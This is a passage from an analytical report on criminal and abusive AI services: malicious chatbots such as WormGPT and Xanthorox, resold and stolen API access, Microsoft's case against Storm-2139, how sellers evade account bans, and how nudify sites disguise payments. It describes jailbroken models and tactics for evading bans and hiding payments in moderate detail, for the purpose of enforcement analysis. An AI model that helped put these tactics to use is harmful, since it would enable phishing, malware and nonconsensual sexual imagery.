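Criminal chatbots appeared in numbers in 2023, and Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) documented that first wave in *Malla*. The title is their short form for a malicious application built on a large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. They used 145 search terms to collect 13,353 listings posted on nine underground marketplaces and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. GPT-4 picked out the listings that looked relevant, and the researchers checked those by hand. Only 25 listings advertised malicious chatbots, and together they offered 14 services.

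The researchers found another 198 chatbots, which they call projects, on Poe and FlowGPT, two public platforms where anyone can publish a chatbot by writing instructions for an existing model. They used a text classifier to narrow 749 search results to 571, then asked each of those chatbots for malicious code, scam websites and phishing emails. They counted a chatbot if it gave at least one usable answer in three tries. Because that test is loose and the classifier selected for "not safe for work" text, some of the 198 were probably made for other purposes, such as erotic role-play.

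The researchers identified eight models behind the services. They read source code where sellers had supplied it, watched the data that some websites exchanged, and used a classifier that recognizes a model from its writing. The two public platforms list the model on each chatbot's page. Four of the models were OpenAI's and two were Anthropic's, so those companies could see and close the accounts the services used. The other two were open-weight models whose makers had not added the usual safety training or filters.

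The services cost about $5 to $199 a month, while a conventional computer worm on the same forums cost $399. WormGPT, the best known of the services, took in $28,325 through two wallets between July 20 and September 12, 2023, or about $515 a day. The researchers traced this income to 84 payments, so at most 84 customers paid through those wallets. Newspapers around the world wrote about WormGPT, but its business was tiny compared with that of a nudify site with hundreds of thousands of visitors.

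Some of those customers probably got nothing. The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and a third service through the sellers' websites but never received access, and forum users reported the same problem. Another seller became suspicious of the researchers' questions and refused to deal with them. They obtained working copies of nine of the 14 services. A few of these produced malicious code that ran and got past antivirus scanners, but most were poor at making scam websites.

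By March 2024, four of the nine services still worked. Two had gone because their websites shut down. The other three stopped working when OpenAI retired two old models on January 4, 2024, apparently without these sellers in mind. The sellers could have switched to a newer model, but they may have found that newer models refused too many requests or that the business wasn't worth the effort.

Warning the platforms had less effect. The researchers reported the chatbots to FlowGPT in October 2023 and to Poe in November, and 150 of the 198 were still available the following March. They found no clear evidence that their reports had caused the other 48 to disappear. One seller kept a demonstration copy on Poe from July 2023 to March 2024, in breach of Poe's rules. Of the 25 original advertisements, 24 stayed up, including some for services that no longer worked.

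### What became of WormGPT

A Portuguese hacker built the original WormGPT on GPT-J, an open-weight model, according to TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum* (2025). Because the weights were public, no model company could have switched WormGPT off. Its maker closed it in 2023 and blamed media attention, though Lin and colleagues found its storefront still online in June 2024.

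Other sellers then took over the name. CyberScoop describes "WormGPTs" as a class of products that sellers usually assemble from open-source models and other tools. Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks examined two that had been advertised on BreachForums, a criminal forum. Hackread's *WormGPT Makes a Comeback Using Jailbroken Grok and Mixtral Models* reports that the advertisements appeared in October 2024 and February 2025, and that customers subscribed to and used both products through Telegram bots. Cato's researchers tested them and concluded that the older one ran on Mistral's Mixtral and the newer one on xAI's Grok.

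A more ambitious product, Xanthorox, was advertised as a private, custom-built AI that ran on its seller's own computers. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a regular report by the Google unit that tracks hackers, found that Xanthorox ran on several outside products, including Google's Gemini. Google disabled all the accounts and projects it could connect to the service. This is better evidence than Cato's tests from outside, since Google could check its own records.

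| Service | Model behind it | Who could cut off the model | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original WormGPT, 2023 | GPT-J (open-weight) | Nobody, once the seller had a copy | Seller closed it after press coverage |
| Three services from the 2023 sample | Older OpenAI models | OpenAI | Stopped when OpenAI retired the models |
| WormGPT version, October 2024 | Mixtral (open-weight) | Whoever hosted the model for the seller, if anyone did | Not reported |
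| WormGPT version, February 2025 | Grok | xAI | Not reported |
| Xanthorox, reported February 2026 | Gemini and other products | Google and the other suppliers | Google closed the accounts it found |

The table has too few cases to establish a trend, but it fits Google Threat Intelligence Group's judgment that criminals struggle to develop their own models and rely on established ones. Sellers have good reason to hide this reliance, because customers who believe a chatbot is private will type things into it that they would never send to Google. Anyone who used Xanthorox's Gemini features was sending requests to Google, regardless of what the advertisement promised.

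Google's action can't have removed everything behind Xanthorox, because the service also depended on other companies' products. Google doesn't say whether those companies also closed the seller's accounts, or whether the seller found a replacement for Gemini.

### Where resold access comes from

A seller who doesn't want an account in his own name can buy access from a reseller. Programs usually access commercial models with an API key, a string of characters sent with each request to identify the account. Anyone who has the key can use the account at its owner's expense.

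Some resellers open ordinary accounts and sell access to them, which the model companies' terms forbid. Others pool many accounts and spread customers' requests across them, so that losing one account barely disrupts service, and others use stolen API keys. Sophos, a security company, has seen sellers in underground markets offer shared accounts and keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Two of the sellers were new to the markets, but their offers quickly attracted interest and other users vouched for them.

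Developers leave keys in code they publish, and criminals run programs that search for them, so thieves often don't have to break into anything. Google Threat Intelligence Group also describes a thriving black market for keys stolen by attacking badly secured open-source AI tools. Two of the tools it names, which combine several companies' models behind one interface, are popular with people whose governments censor the internet. In March 2026 a criminal group compromised another widely used tool of this type, and Google expects many keys belonging to the tool's users may have leaked.

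The legitimate owner of a stolen key usually loses money first. Closing the account would also punish this victim, so the model company has to cancel the key and leave the account open. That takes longer than banning a criminal's own account.

### An audit of unofficial resellers

Most customers of unofficial resellers want a cheaper model, or one that its maker won't sell in their country. OpenAI, for example, doesn't offer direct API access in China, Russia or Iran. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", their term for resellers that operate in blocked regions, sell access through their own keys and don't disclose how they reach the models.

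The researchers looked for shadow APIs in the published code of papers from two AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used a commercial model's API, 21 went through a shadow API. The researchers then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the addresses of those shadow APIs, collected any new addresses from the results, and repeated the search until no more appeared. They found 17 services, which had been used in 187 research papers, at least 116 of them peer-reviewed.

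The operators of these services are almost as hard to identify as those of nudify sites. Individuals who disclose no verifiable identity run 15 of the 17, and only one has a valid company registration. Four of the services had shut down by the time the paper appeared, leaving their customers without access.

The researchers bought access to eight models from each of three popular services, 24 products in all. They identified the model behind each product by sending it a fixed set of questions and comparing its answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 (46 percent) didn't match the model advertised. The method seems sound, because in a trial on models the researchers set up themselves, it flagged a correctly labeled model as a mismatch only 3 percent of the time. At that rate, testing 24 correctly labeled products would produce about one false alarm.

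In four of the 11 mismatches, however, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same company, which suggests carelessness or convenience more than fraud. The two worst-looking cases were products sold as GPT-5 whose answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But they scored only two to eight percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a mathematics competition test, which a model that small could hardly do. The sellers may well have substituted another model, but the method probably identified the wrong one.

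A product can pass the identity test and still be defective. All three services seemed to supply the genuine Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 percent at each of them, compared with 84 percent at Google. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the sellers had switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning to save money. The three services may also share a supplier, since their results were almost identical. Services that charged more were not reliably better.

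These findings cover three services in late 2025, and the researchers don't extend them to the other 14. They also cover only services that academics used. A criminal who buys resold access probably faces at least as much cheating, since he can't complain to anyone.

### Lawful customers and criminals in the same account

By this report's definition, a shadow API isn't an abusive AI service, because people mainly use it for ordinary work. It does break the model company's terms. Zhang and colleagues say the sellers also break Chinese rules, but they don't treat researchers who use a shadow API as guilty of misconduct. A reseller that offers stolen keys with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities is an abusive AI service.

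The model company can't easily tell a reseller's abusive customers from its legitimate ones. A reseller may send requests from a thousand customers through one account, and the company sees only that account. If three of the thousand are writing phishing emails, their requests make up a tiny part of the traffic. The company can ban the account, which cuts off the other 997, or block the individual requests, which leaves the three free to keep trying.

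Resold models aren't necessarily more likely to comply with harmful requests than official ones. Zhang and colleagues also sent harmful requests to three of the models, using published techniques for getting around safeguards. The resold Gemini 2.5 Flash gave less harmful answers than the official one at all three services, scoring about 0.67 against 0.90 on one test. For the other two models, the resold versions were sometimes more harmful and sometimes less. Resellers are useful to criminals mainly because they hide users' identities and don't check them.

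### Microsoft against Storm-2139

The best-documented case of stolen access began in July 2024. According to an account Microsoft published the following May, its staff noticed that someone was using a customer's stolen key to make sexualized images of celebrities, and they canceled the key. More stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board, and the company began a wider investigation.

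Microsoft calls the network behind this Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network's members into creators, who wrote the software; providers, who adapted it and supplied it to customers, often at different levels of service and price; and users, who made the images. Customers received a simple program for requesting images, a relay that forwarded the requests using stolen keys, and instructions for producing content that Microsoft prohibits. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that customers made thousands of harmful images.

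Microsoft's complaint describes its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models, as a limited service with eligibility rules, and Azure customers must supply an accurate name, location and contact details. The members of Storm-2139 avoided these checks by using keys that belonged to approved customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

Microsoft also monitored how customers used the service. Its software flags harmful requests and looks for repeated abuse, and employees can then review the flagged material, which the company keeps for up to 30 days. Microsoft normally emails customers and gives them time to explain before suspending them. When someone is using a stolen key, the email goes to the victim, which can still help because the victim may not have known about the theft.

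In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) reports that the judge allowed Microsoft to seize a website the company considered central to the scheme. Microsoft lawyer Steven Masada wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the seizure would help the company learn who was behind the operation and how it made money.

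After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, members of the network discussed which of them Microsoft had sued. Some posted the names, photographs and personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Others wrote to the lawyers to accuse one another. In February, Microsoft named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations.

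This reaction is good evidence that the lawsuit frightened some of the network's members, and their accusations helped the investigators. Microsoft also presents it as proof that the lawsuit disrupted the network and deterred its members. But some members published their opponents' personal details, which suggests they weren't very frightened, and Microsoft hasn't reported how many of the network's customers stopped.

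Part of the network could probably have continued without the seized website. The complaint describes several relays with different operators. Two were set up to reach other companies' models as well as Microsoft's, and another was designed for Google's cloud service with what looked like stolen Google keys. Canceling Microsoft's keys and seizing one site wouldn't have stopped a relay with working Google keys. An anonymous informant claimed that one relay had more than 3,500 users, but the informant was trying to blame somebody else and Microsoft hasn't confirmed the number.

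It is unknown whether Storm-2139 resumed. In May 2025, Microsoft said it was still dismantling the network and would keep monitoring it. Nine months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a thriving market in stolen keys, so the wider trade did continue.

According to the complaint, three of the seven alleged users whom Microsoft had not yet named had apparently made nothing that broke its content rules. Even a service built on stolen keys and celebrity pornography seems to have attracted some people who only wanted free or cheap access.

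Microsoft could reduce the supply of stolen keys, without suing anyone, by replacing keys as the default for most Azure services with a sign-in system that ties access to a verified identity. It already advises customers to use such a system or to replace their keys regularly. Fewer customers would then have a permanent key to expose. Developers would find the system less convenient, which is probably why the companies haven't insisted on it.

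### After an account ban

The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes what some hackers do to survive bans. One group linked to China tried to use a publicly available program that automatically opens premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Another Chinese group combined accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so that a ban by one company would leave it with the other two. Some of the hackers also rely on free trials, so each new account costs them almost nothing.

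Both of these groups spy on governments and companies, so they may be more skilled and patient than someone selling a chatbot for $90 a month. But the software the groups used is public, and Google says both criminals and state hackers now seek this kind of access. A criminal seller could also buy from a reseller that has already built a pool.

Bans still cost a seller money, and faster bans cost more. Suppose, hypothetically, that a seller needs ten accounts at $20 each. If the model company takes a month to find and close them, he spends $200 a month on replacements. If it takes two days, he spends $3,000, almost a fifth of the roughly $16,000 a month that Lin and colleagues estimated WormGPT earned. He also has to open 150 accounts a month and deal with customers whose chatbot keeps failing. How quickly a company bans accounts therefore matters more than how many it bans in total. This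 calculation doesn't apply to free trials or stolen keys, since the seller isn't paying for subscriptions.

A company can ban a returning seller quickly only if it recognizes him. Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends looking for network data associated with services that combine accounts, and says such data helped its own disruption efforts. If 40 new accounts connect through one relay, the company can review them together instead of waiting for each to break a rule. This method will also flag lawful customers of shadow APIs, so a match is better treated as a reason to look closer than as grounds for an automatic ban.

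The content of requests can also help identify a returning seller. A criminal chatbot normally adds its seller's standing instructions to each customer's message, and the seller will probably keep using those instructions after moving to a new account. Microsoft could compare the instructions across accounts using its 30-day store of requests. In the Storm-2139 case, the company also used Content Credentials, a record of origin that it attaches to AI-made images, to trace many of the images it found to its own service.

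When a seller pools accounts from three companies, each company can see only its own accounts. Google might ban 20 accounts while the seller's other 40, at OpenAI and Anthropic, keep working. The companies could shut down the pool by telling one another which relays they have found, but they would have to do so within hours, because the operator can move to a new relay. Their threat reports, published every few months, are too slow.

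Open-weight models are the last resort for a seller who has lost every commercial account. GPT-J was enough to start WormGPT in 2023, and open-weight models are much better now. Yet Xanthorox's seller chose commercial products and lied about it, which suggests that running a good model himself was too expensive or too much work, or that customers noticed the difference. These obstacles shrink as open-weight models improve, so the model companies are probably losing power over this trade.

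### What identity checks add

A model company could require proof of identity before it opens an account. In the example above, if a seller had to pay $50 for forged documents for each account, replacing his ten accounts every two days would cost $10,500 a month, about two-thirds of WormGPT's income. He would also have to pay for forged documents to use free trials, and automatic sign-up would be much harder.

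Forged documents can defeat identity checks. internetcases' *Computer Crime* summarizes a May 2026 decision in a different Microsoft lawsuit, against people who sold the digital certificates that make software look trustworthy. The defendants had passed identity checks using shell companies and forged government IDs. Microsoft canceled more than 200 certificates in October 2025 but did not stop the sellers, and the judge took this as a reason to let the company seize their domain. Certificates may be worth far more to a criminal than a chatbot account, so the same forgery might not be profitable for a small seller of chatbot access.

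Identity checks also don't stop people from using stolen keys, as Storm-2139 showed. They might even increase demand for keys stolen from verified businesses by making new accounts harder to open.

Lawful users would bear most of the burden because there are so many more of them. They would have to give a copy of a passport to a company that may already hold their private conversations, and a leak could expose both. Some have no suitable document, and others, such as journalists working under a hostile government, have good reason to stay anonymous. Those who can't or won't comply may go to a shadow API that doesn't require identification, where their innocent traffic would help hide criminals' requests.

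Zhang and colleagues propose the opposite approach for academics, with lower prices, sponsored access, and collaborations in which a partner in a permitted country runs the requests. Each time a researcher moves from a reseller to an official account, the reseller's remaining traffic becomes slightly more suspicious, and banning the reseller does slightly less harm. These measures would not help ordinary customers in China or Russia, whom the model companies would still exclude.

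A company can also ask for more proof of identity only where the risk is greater. Microsoft lets only approved customers take full control of the content filters on its OpenAI models. A similar rule could apply to accounts that send very large numbers of requests or pass on requests from the public. It would require a reseller with a thousand customers to identify itself without affecting a student who wants help with an essay.

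## Payment after card companies withdraw

A business has to identify itself before it can take card payments, so card companies already run the sort of check that model companies might adopt. Most mainstream payment companies also forbid the sale of fake nudes, and many forbid adult content altogether. Some nudify services still collect money by hiding what they sell, and others use payment methods in which no bank checks the seller.

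### How a card payment works

When a customer buys $10 worth of credits on a website, the checkout page sends his card number to a payment intermediary such as Stripe, which handles card payments for online sellers. The intermediary forwards the request to an acquiring bank, which accepts card payments for the seller through a merchant account. The acquiring bank asks the customer's bank, through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, to approve the purchase. If that bank approves, the money comes back along the same route and the companies take their fees. Stripe's standard charge was 2.9 percent plus 30 cents, according to 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*, which would leave the seller $9.41.

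The same charge on a single $1 image would come to 33 cents, which is probably one reason nudify sites sell credits in bundles. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found that most bundles cost between $10 and $50.

The intermediary or the acquiring bank can reject the seller's application or close his account, which stops his card sales at once. The card network has no contract with him, but it can order the acquiring bank to drop him and fine the bank if it doesn't. The customer's bank can decline a purchase, but only for its own cardholders. The acquiring bank has the strongest reason to be careful, because it may have to refund customers who dispute a charge after the seller has vanished.

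Mastercard keeps a list of sellers whose accounts banks have closed, and other banks check it before they open a new account. An operator who has lost an account therefore needs a new company name or somebody else's account. This often works, because a bank sees the seller's name, type of business and sales but not the photos that customers upload.

### Card logos on nudify sites

ISD's automated survey of 181 nudify sites found references to Square on 39 of them, Stripe on 27, PayPal on 20, Visa on 19 and Mastercard on 14. ISD warns that a name or logo doesn't prove a site has a working account, and it found no evidence that the payment companies knew about these sites. Operators can display a familiar logo just to reassure customers.

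The counts are also rough because they include words on the page as well as code. Only two of the 27 references to Stripe were in a site's code. If the software also searched for the bare word "square", some of the 39 sites may only be describing square images. The number of nudify sites that can charge a card is unknown.

### Sellers in disguise

In February 2024 Bellingcat reported that Clothoff, Nudify, Undress and DrawNudes had used or tried to use more than a dozen payment companies. One of Nudify's web addresses sent card customers to a blandly named AI photo page that charged them through Stripe. Clothoff employed "dealers", salespeople who arranged payments by chat at any hour. One dealer sent a link to what looked like a computer repair shop, which used Shopify's software and took payments through PayPal. To PayPal, the payment would probably have looked like an ordinary sale by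 a small repair business.

The services also sold through marketplaces. Clothoff sold game keys on G2A and also accepted "skins", decorative items that video game players trade for real money. A Telegram bot sent buyers to IGV, another games marketplace, to buy a "VIP Member" package that was really credit for fake nudes. The account selling it made about 200 sales in a week. Undress took monthly subscriptions through Patreon, where creators charge their fans.

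When a nudify service sells through a marketplace, the card payment goes to the marketplace, a genuine company with its own merchant account. A bank or card network could stop these sales only by cutting off the whole marketplace, so in practice the marketplace has to stop them by refusing the seller.

Most of the companies acted after Bellingcat contacted them. The Stripe account stopped working, the PayPal account disappeared and the fake repair shop went offline. Patreon suspended the Undress page, and Skinsback, which handled the trades in skins, closed Clothoff's account. IGV did not reply. But each company dealt only with the account reporters had found. The services kept rotating their payment options and showed different ones to visitors from different countries.

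A payment company could search for these fronts itself by comparing new sellers' pages with those it has already shut down, as Meta does with copies of banned ads. Bellingcat found that the four services' payment pages used the same template, and three of the pages named the same company as copyright holder.

Seventeen months later, Lakatos and Mantzarlis found that some of the 85 nudify sites they reviewed were taking card payments with the help of Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo and Telegram. Bellingcat had already reported on Coinbase and PayPal. Some sites dealt with these companies directly, and others used an intermediary called Luxury Fintech. Such an intermediary can hide the sites because the payment company may see one financial firm as its customer instead of several sellers of fake nudes. Closing Luxury Fintech's accounts could have stopped card sales at every site that relied on it,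 but it is unclear how many did.

### Cards that buy cryptocurrency

Some nudify sites have a "pay by card" button that leads to a company selling cryptocurrency. The customer buys, say, $10 worth of coins by card, and the company sends them to the nudify operator. The customer's bank sees a purchase from a lawful cryptocurrency business. Bellingcat found that Nudify used Alchemy Pay in this way, and that its page accepted Visa, Mastercard, Apple Pay and Google Pay. Mercuryo also sells cryptocurrency to people paying by card.

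The cryptocurrency seller is in the best position to refuse these payments because it knows which wallet receives the coins, and often which website opened its checkout page. Its acquiring bank could only cut off the whole company, and a customer's bank could block cryptocurrency purchases, but either step would also stop a lot of lawful business. Card networks could instead require cryptocurrency sellers to check who receives the coins, and drop those that don't.

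### Direct payment in cryptocurrency

A customer who already owns cryptocurrency can pay the operator without a card company. ISD found references to cryptocurrency on 24 of the 181 sites, and 20 of them displayed a wallet address. The true number is probably higher because some payment systems create a new address for each sale, which an automated survey can't detect. One site with more than a million visitors a month accepted 12 different cryptocurrencies.

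Many operators still depend on a company to handle cryptocurrency payments, and that company can close their accounts. In 2024, customers who chose to pay Clothoff or DrawNudes in cryptocurrency reached the same Coinbase account, named "ClothOffAI", although Coinbase prohibits adult content. Bellingcat also found the services using the cryptocurrency processors NOWPayments and Plisio.

An operator who gives customers his own wallet address needs no payment processor, and nobody can stop an ordinary Bitcoin transfer to it. The remaining checks are at the exchanges, where customers buy coins and the operator eventually sells them for ordinary money. Stablecoins are easier to control. One nudify site pays its affiliates in USDT, for example, and the issuer of USDT can freeze the coins in a particular wallet. Investigators can also follow payments to a published address, whereas a card seller's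 records are private.

### Telegram Stars

A customer buys Telegram Stars through the Apple or Google app store with the card stored on their phone, then spends them on credits for fake nudes. According to Jarvis, Telegram requires bots that sell digital goods to take payment in Stars, and Telegram's invoices don't ask the buyer for a name or card details.

With Stars, the operator needs no merchant account, and customers don't have to trust a nudify service with their card numbers. At least four of the 28 sites that ISD examined closely accepted Stars, as did most of the nudify bots it found on Telegram. Many of the bots accepted only Stars or other in-app payments.

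Other illicit sellers also collect payment through Telegram. *Binge, Bot, Repeat* (2026), a study of video piracy on the platform, found that two of the channels it examined sold access through bots using Telegram's built-in payment system. The bots revealed payment instructions only after a user started a conversation, so software that scans public posts would miss those instructions.

Apple and Google can't see which bot receives the Stars they sell. They could require Telegram to remove nudify bots as a condition of selling Stars, or stop selling Stars entirely, which would also hurt every lawful seller on Telegram. Telegram knows which bot receives each payment and can refuse a single seller. It could also withhold Stars that a bot has earned but not cashed out, which would cost the operator more than losing a free account.

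### Private individuals as collectors

The site that accepted 12 cryptocurrencies also recruited dealers to collect money for it. Customers pay the dealers through Venmo, Cash App, Zelle, Revolut and similar person-to-person payment services, and the dealers pass the money on, presumably after taking a share. ISD found that the site advertised for dealers through a public Google form and promised them $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

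Bellingcat found the same method at Clothoff in 2024. One dealer offered a personal PayPal account. When the reporters asked to pay through PhonePe, an Indian payment app, they received a code for a different person's account. Each payment looked like one person sending money to another, so the payment companies had no seller to check.

The number of payments may expose the dealers. A dealer who keeps 10 percent has to handle $10,000 to $50,000 a month to earn what the advertisement promises. At $20 a sale, that is 500 to 2,500 payments, mostly from strangers. If he keeps half, he still receives 100 to 500. A payment app could notice this pattern and close the account without knowing what the money was for.

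The operator could then recruit somebody else. But a dealer usually has an account in his own name, so police can find him much more easily than they can find an operator with a company in Belize. He also knows where he sent the money, and if he took the work because an advertisement said it was easy, he may be willing to talk.

### Civitai under pressure

Nudify operators can hide from payment companies partly because they have no reputation to protect. Civitai, a large site backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, does have one. Its users share image models and the small add-on files that adapt them. Much of its use is lawful, so it isn't an abusive AI service, but people also used its add-ons to make fake nudes. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on the site and found that 33,804, about 15 percent, were flagged as made to reproduce a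 real person.

Civitai sells "Buzz", a currency that users spend on generating images and could also use to commission work from one another. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, studied 14 months of these requests and found that tools for steering a model dominated them. A customer who has bought such a tool can keep using it whatever happens to the site's payments.

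According to Civitai (2025), payment processors told it in January 2025 to remove all adult content or lose the ability to take payments. Civitai made smaller changes instead. In April it banned content showing incest, self-harm and several fetishes. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai also stopped people from earning money from content depicting real people and made such content harder to find.

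The changes didn't satisfy the card processor, which withdrew on May 22, a day earlier than announced. Civitai told users in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that the new rules had been enough only to open talks with specialist processors. Later that month Civitai banned models made to depict real people. It said the ban was required to continue those talks and also cited new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

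Payment companies had thus pushed Civitai into a rule that years of press criticism had not produced. Their demand covered all adult content, including lawful pictures of invented people, not just fake nudes. Civitai lost its card payments even after giving up some of that content, and a company that expects to be cut off anyway has less reason to compromise.

Civitai then tried gift cards and cryptocurrency. The number of people buying Buzz fell 53 percent, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. In October, Civitai turned a version of its site without adult content into a separate business that takes cards through Stripe. The announcement said Civitai would stop asking for permission, but it did not reverse the ban on models of real people.

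In April 2026, Civitai moved its adult content to a separate site that accepts only cryptocurrency, according to Sogni, a competitor. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* confirm that the separate site exists.

### Where the banned models went

Users had started organizing an archive before the ban took effect. They downloaded more than 5,000 of the models and reuploaded them to Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face's rules prohibit nonconsensual sexual content, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) notes that some offending models remained available after removals.

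The 5,000 models equal about one-seventh of the 33,804 in the earlier survey. The two counts may not cover exactly the same files, and people also kept private copies. Even so, a newcomer would probably have had more trouble finding a model of a particular woman.

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found, across eight sites, 23,947 models made for purposes that hosting sites prohibit or restrict. Almost half of those that appeared in April 2025 did so on April 24, the day after Civitai changed its rules, on an archive that indexes models from other sites. The archive still gave access to 997 models that Civitai had removed.

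Wang and colleagues also report that Civitai's new rules barely affected the number of new models of this kind, which went from 451 in April to 446 in May. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the ban on depicting real people, because the ban came late in May and only 935 of the 23,947 models were made to depict real people. Most were for sexual content in general. The count also seems to include only models still on the site when the researchers collected their data, so it would miss those Civitai had deleted.

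The archive's weak point may be its storage. Wang and colleagues followed links from 2,099 of its entries to 3,820 files on Hugging Face, which 424 accounts had uploaded. Hugging Face could review those accounts in a few days, although the uploaders could move the files again.

Model makers can also earn money without Civitai's payment system. Wang and colleagues found 1,393 links to outside pages in the model descriptions they studied, 43 percent of them to sites such as Patreon and Ko-fi, where fans pay creators directly. One group, linked to 668 models, listed 914 completed commissions. Its models were mainly pornographic or copied fictional characters, but someone who makes models of real people could sell them the same way. Refusing Civitai's card payments does not stop these sales, so Patreon and Ko-fi would have to act as well.

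In July 2025 Tensor.Art, another site for sharing models and generating images, "temporarily" restricted pornography and models of celebrities, citing pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. If several large sites restrict the same models within months, the people who make them have fewer convenient places to post them.

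### The attorneys general's letter

On August 22, 2025, state and territory attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Apple Pay and Google Pay about sellers of deepfake pornography. The letter had 47 signatories from both parties, according to *State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Tech and Payment Platforms* (2025), a press release from the National Association of Attorneys General. Payment Expert's *US Attorneys General press payments firms to act on AI image monetisation* (2025) reports that the letter urged the companies to be more aggressive in finding these sellers and cutting off their payments. It also asked the companies to explain their existing controls and commit to doing more.

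Its most useful demand was that payment companies look for such sellers themselves. Missoula Current quotes a passage that calls for the companies to be "actively working to identify and remove" these sellers, rather than acting only when somebody reports a connection. Bellingcat's experience supports the demand, since companies closed accounts that had stayed open until a reporter called.

Missoula Current compares the request with Visa's and Mastercard's 2020 decision to stop processing payments on Pornhub because of videos of sexual assault. That was simpler because Pornhub was one well-known site, whereas the card networks first have to find a nudify operator who sells through a fake repair shop.

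It is unclear what any of the six companies changed after the letter, which was a request and did not compel them to act. ISD still found card branding on nudify sites in March 2026, but sites could display it even if the companies had closed every account. The ten leading sites that Indicator tracks had slightly more visits in October than in April, but visits two months after the letter are poor evidence about payments, since a site can keep its visitors while losing sales.

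The attorneys general could ask the companies how many accounts they closed for selling fake nudes, and how many of those accounts they found without an outside report. The second number would show whether the companies had met the letter's main demand.

### How many customers the substitutes lose

Researchers have measured what happened to spam pharmacies and DDoS-for-hire sites when they lost card payments, but nobody appears to have measured this for nudify services. Civitai's count of buyers is the closest substitute, but it doesn't isolate the effect of losing cards. The new content rules probably also drove some people away. Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, banned sexual content from its models at the end of July, and Civitai had to remove some of those models from its generator, according to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). Civitai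 also blocked British visitors that summer because it couldn't afford to comply with the UK's Online Safety Act.

Civitai had also encouraged users to buy annual memberships and large packs of Buzz before the cards stopped working. Those who did had less reason to buy anything in September, so Civitai probably lost fewer people than the 53 percent fall in buyers suggests. Civitai has not published its revenue, which would have fallen by less than 53 percent if the remaining buyers were its biggest spenders.

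A nudify site could lose more than Civitai did, because someone who wants one fake nude can try a competitor that still takes cards, while many of Civitai's users had invested time in the site. But the loss could also be smaller, because a nudify operator can open another disguised checkout, whereas Civitai announced that it had lost its processor. Some customers may also prefer a payment that won't appear on a card statement under a revealing name.

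Each substitute has different disadvantages for the customer and the operator.

| Way to pay | Extra trouble for the customer | Extra cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Card, with the seller disguised | An unfamiliar shop name | A new front whenever a company closes the old one |
| Card that buys cryptocurrency | Possible identity check, or refusal by his bank | The cryptocurrency seller's fee |
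| Direct cryptocurrency | Getting a wallet and coins | Discounts to persuade customers |
| Telegram Stars | Needs a Telegram account | The app store's share, up to 30 percent |
| Private collector | Paying a stranger, with little hope of a refund | The collector's share |

The operators' behavior suggests that customers dislike paying directly in cryptocurrency. Bellingcat found that Nudify published detailed instructions for buying it through PayPal, and ISD found Telegram bots that gave a discount for paying with it. The discount could also be a way for operators to pass on part of what they save by avoiding the app stores' share. But the large site that accepted 12 cryptocurrencies would hardly have promised dealers up to $5,000 a month if its customers were content to pay in cryptocurrency.

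Services that take payment in Telegram Stars probably lose the fewest customers, at least among people who already use Telegram. Buying Stars takes a few taps on a phone, which is easier than typing a card number into an unfamiliar website. Bots that rely on Stars would be barely affected if Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments for every nudify website.

Researchers could measure some of the losses without buying anything, by recording the payment options on the same sites every week and tracking payments to the 20 sites that published wallet addresses. If a site's card button disappears and payments to its wallet don't rise, few of its card customers have switched to cryptocurrency. Civitai could supply better evidence by publishing the number of buyers at its card-taking site since October 2025, which would show how many people return when they can pay by card again.

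## What earlier payment crackdowns achieved

Researchers observed three older illegal trades as they lost their card payments. Sellers of counterfeit software nearly disappeared, while unlicensed online pharmacies mostly found other banks. A large DDoS-for-hire service, which sold attacks that flood a target with traffic, lost about half its income.

### Three banks behind the spam

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the point where a spam business is easiest to stop. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam sent between August and October 2010, and sorted the shops behind them into 45 affiliate programs and brands selling drugs, replica watches and software. They then attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards. Of these, 76 got as far as a bank's approval, and the card issuer gave them records naming the acquiring bank for each.

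The researchers found only 13 banks. Three of them handled more than 95 percent of the goods when the programs were weighted by the amount of spam that advertised them.

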